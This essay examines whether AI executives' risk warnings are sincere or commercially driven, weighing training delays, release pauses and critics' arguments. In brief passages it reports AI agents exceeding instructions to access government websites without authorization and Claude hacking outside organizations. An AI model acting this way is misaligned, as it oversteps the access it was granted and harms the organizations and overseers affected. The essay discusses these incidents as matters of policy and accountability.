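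The idea that executives say what their audience wants to hear doesn't easily explain Altman's September 2026 speech. The White House had little sympathy for a slowdown, so he wasn't telling the government what it wanted to hear. He may have been speaking to frightened voters instead, but the explanation could fit any speech if we choose the audience afterward.

Musk had no chatbot to sell when he compared AI to nuclear weapons in 2014, so advertising doesn't explain his early warnings. Commercial interest is a more plausible explanation for his support of a pause in March 2023. He incorporated X.AI in Nevada on March 9, and the open letter he signed appeared on March 22. The proposed pause would have held OpenAI back while barely affecting a new company with no model. After launching xAI, he still put the odds of disaster at 10 to 20 percent, but his main remedy became a truth-seeking AI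 of the kind his company was building. His support for California's SB 1047 in 2024 is the main evidence against a purely commercial explanation, because the bill would have burdened xAI too.

Zuckerberg also warned in both 2024 and 2025 about a few companies controlling AI, but he changed his proposed remedy from open weights to assistants run by Meta. He became cautious about open weights in July 2025, a year before the hacking incidents, so those incidents can't explain the change. Commercial interest can explain it, since he told investors that sharing models might mainly help competitors. He still opposed a coordinated slowdown when Meta reported an incident of its own in August 2026. His skepticism about doomsday warnings dates from 2017, which is consistent with sincere belief. Advertising is a poor explanation for that skepticism, because more alarm would make Meta's models sound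 more powerful.

For Musk and Zuckerberg, then, commercial interest explains the choice of remedy better than the choice of danger.

Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, 2026, about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Both of his stated reasons, AI self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack, arose that summer, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so the timing alone doesn't show whether those events or the company's interests prompted his call. Quartz had called the timing of his January essay "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated Claude the same day, but AI companies release updates so often that this is weak evidence of a commercial motive.

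Investors' reactions to his warnings are more informative. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in the technology publication The Information, describes a private meeting with investors and advisers earlier in the year. One of the company's directors proposed an image campaign about the promise of AI in drug discovery. Amodei refused on the spot, saying the technology raised a more existential question. One investor said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. These people had a lot of money at stake, and some evidently thought his gloom was bad for business.

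But in July Anthropic ran a television commercial during the World Cup that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones. The narrator said people had to ask hard questions about AI. The company was using danger in its advertising, whatever Amodei's motives were.

Differences in audience best explain why one person says different things in the same period. In October 2025, after President Trump's AI adviser accused Anthropic of making "woke AI", Amodei published a long statement saying that its models weren't politically biased and that it supported American leadership in AI, as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports. This accommodation had limits, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms four months later.

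### What the warnings have cost

Leaders' willingness to accept a financial loss is a better test of their sincerity than the timing of their warnings. Suppose a sincere leader and an insincere one would each warn about AI 80 percent of the time, because the warning helps both. Hearing the warning wouldn't help you distinguish them. But suppose the sincere leader would accept an expensive delay half the time, and the insincere one only a tenth of the time. The sincere leader is five times as likely to accept the delay, so if you initially thought a leader was equally likely to be sincere or insincere, you should be about 83 percent confident of sincerity after seeing that leader accept it.

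On November 30, 2026, in the second half of "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei listed what Anthropic was doing without waiting for a law:

- Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security teams can still use it.
- It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January.
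- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse. It also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders.
- It brought in the embedded evaluators that Amodei had promised in September. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, names METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

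The Straits Times adds that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could use up half of it. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence than one forced by an incident.

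Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may not have been rewarding caution, however. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that rumors had spread over the weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown.

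Holding back a release is good evidence that a company worries about misuse by customers, because the company loses sales. It is weaker evidence that the company worries about runaway self-improvement, because the company can still use the model to speed up its own research. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to sell and was using heavily for coding and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

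The 14-day wait restricts Anthropic's own research, so it is directly relevant to self-improvement. But it is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Parekh adds that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

Judging safety measures by their cost can be unfair to Anthropic, because its strategy is partly to show that safety can be cheap. In 2025 its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that if the company could restrain itself without an economic hit, other companies might follow, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. A cheap safeguard that every company adopts could do more good than an expensive one that only its developer uses. But cheap safeguards tell outsiders less about a company's motives, as does asking for a coordinated slowdown, which Amodei wrote in September would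 not sacrifice developers' "commercial advantage".

OpenAI has made the most comparable sacrifices. After the August slowdown, it paused training of its most advanced models again in September, when it disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. A week later it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers want, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior.

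| Company | What it gave up in 2026 | Why the evidence is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least six weeks of pretraining, some releases, and 14 days' research use of each new frontier model | The wait is short and experimental |
| OpenAI | Training time in August and September, and the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The training pauses followed incidents |
| Google DeepMind | No comparable delay announced | Internal delays may not be public |
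| Meta | Several months of sales or use of its Muse agent | One product, by Zuckerberg's own account |
| xAI | Some of Grok's image-editing features | Regulators and the public were pressing it to act |

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar tool and began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April. Public evidence of commercial sacrifice is weakest for Google and xAI, although Hassabis and Musk both endorsed pacing AI development.

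### Amodei's defense and Häggström's criticism

Nathan Calvin of Encode listed nine things that seemed to contradict Anthropic's warnings, including computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the leaked bill. Amodei replied in October, defending the company's record. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. He said Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, which "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). He also cited the company's strict biology filters, its refusal to sell to firms controlled from China, its clash with the Pentagon, and its contribution of 5 percent of its stock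 to a public benefit fund. He regarded the computing deals and research spending as ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown.

Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. This matters for Mythos because a company that releases a powerful hacking tool too early may face lawsuits and government action, so it has self-interested as well as moral reasons to wait.

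Two of Calvin's charges are harder to dismiss. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that incidents in which Claude had hacked outside organizations were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from that wording, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic had downplayed to lawmakers the same kind of behavior that Amodei treated as a warning to the whole industry in September.

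The other charge concerns the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped from its safety policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic gave up this promise mainly because the overall risk depends on every developer, so it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Amodei defends the change as necessary, but a promise that a company drops under competitive pressure is poor evidence of how much it will sacrifice. The delay in November is stronger evidence because Anthropic accepted it while its rivals were still close behind.

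Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers even that far too little. In September he compared Amodei to a man driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who proposes to slow down to 50 when he needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says the 14-day wait shows he should have written 85 instead of 50.

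Häggström estimates that if AI reaches the point of no return after six more generations of Claude, six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days. On the same assumptions, the wait Amodei recommends for the law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. That falls within the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk, while 84 days is far too short. Häggström assumes that all other progress stops during each wait, so the real delay would probably be shorter in both cases.

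He also argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. In the essay he was criticizing, Amodei writes that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that careful choices can make it very small. They disagree, then, partly about whether AI can be built safely. Amodei's plan is indefensible if Häggström is right that extinction is its likely result, but a company that stops might leave everyone worse off if safety is achievable and careless rivals would take its place.

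Many people who share Amodei's fears side with Häggström. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its market debut to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. If the company meant its warnings purely as marketing, critics can now use them to judge its conduct.

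### Karpf on who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, argues in a September essay that financial interests influence even well-intentioned people in predictable ways, so the dispute shouldn't depend on whether executives are sincere. He grants that Amodei believes what he says, though he doesn't grant this for Altman or Musk. But he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and will change if they get in its way. For example, a law requiring every company to adopt tests Anthropic already runs would cost its competitors more. Karpf therefore wants elected governments to set the pace, and cites former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan's point that the agency could already be much tougher on AI companies.

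He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that METR lacks the staff and independence to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has published uncomfortable findings, such as its November estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, but publishing them doesn't give it the power to stop a training run.

Karpf predicted that the proposals would weaken, and in October the leaked bill was much weaker than Amodei's June essay. The November principles fit his theory less well because they go well beyond what Anthropic already does. They would let the government block the company's training runs and impose a wait several times longer than the one it has adopted. Karpf's main point, that the public shouldn't have to depend on a chief executive's sincerity, holds either way.

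### Whether catastrophe talk diverts attention

Other critics object to the subject of the warnings. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, responded to the open letter that Musk had signed. They argued that it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored harm that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic media. Talk of a future superintelligence can also make its developer seem like a protector, when the immediate problem may be the developer's own conduct.

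Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophic risks throughout.

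This is good evidence that alarming headlines don't crowd out ordinary people's other worries, but weaker evidence about legislators, newspapers and research funders, who have limited time, space and money. Amodei did ask senators in 2023 to concentrate on large-scale misuse instead of short-term problems such as bias. But the AI developers that Saeri and colleagues studied were far more likely to acknowledge discrimination than misalignment. Regulators in several countries also acted against Grok's sexualized images in January 2026, the month Amodei published 20,000 words on catastrophic risk.

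The diversion argument is most convincing when a leader warns about distant dangers while resisting rules on present ones. Musk comes closest to this pattern. He has warned of annihilation for years, but when the British government objected to those images, he accused it of looking for an excuse for censorship.
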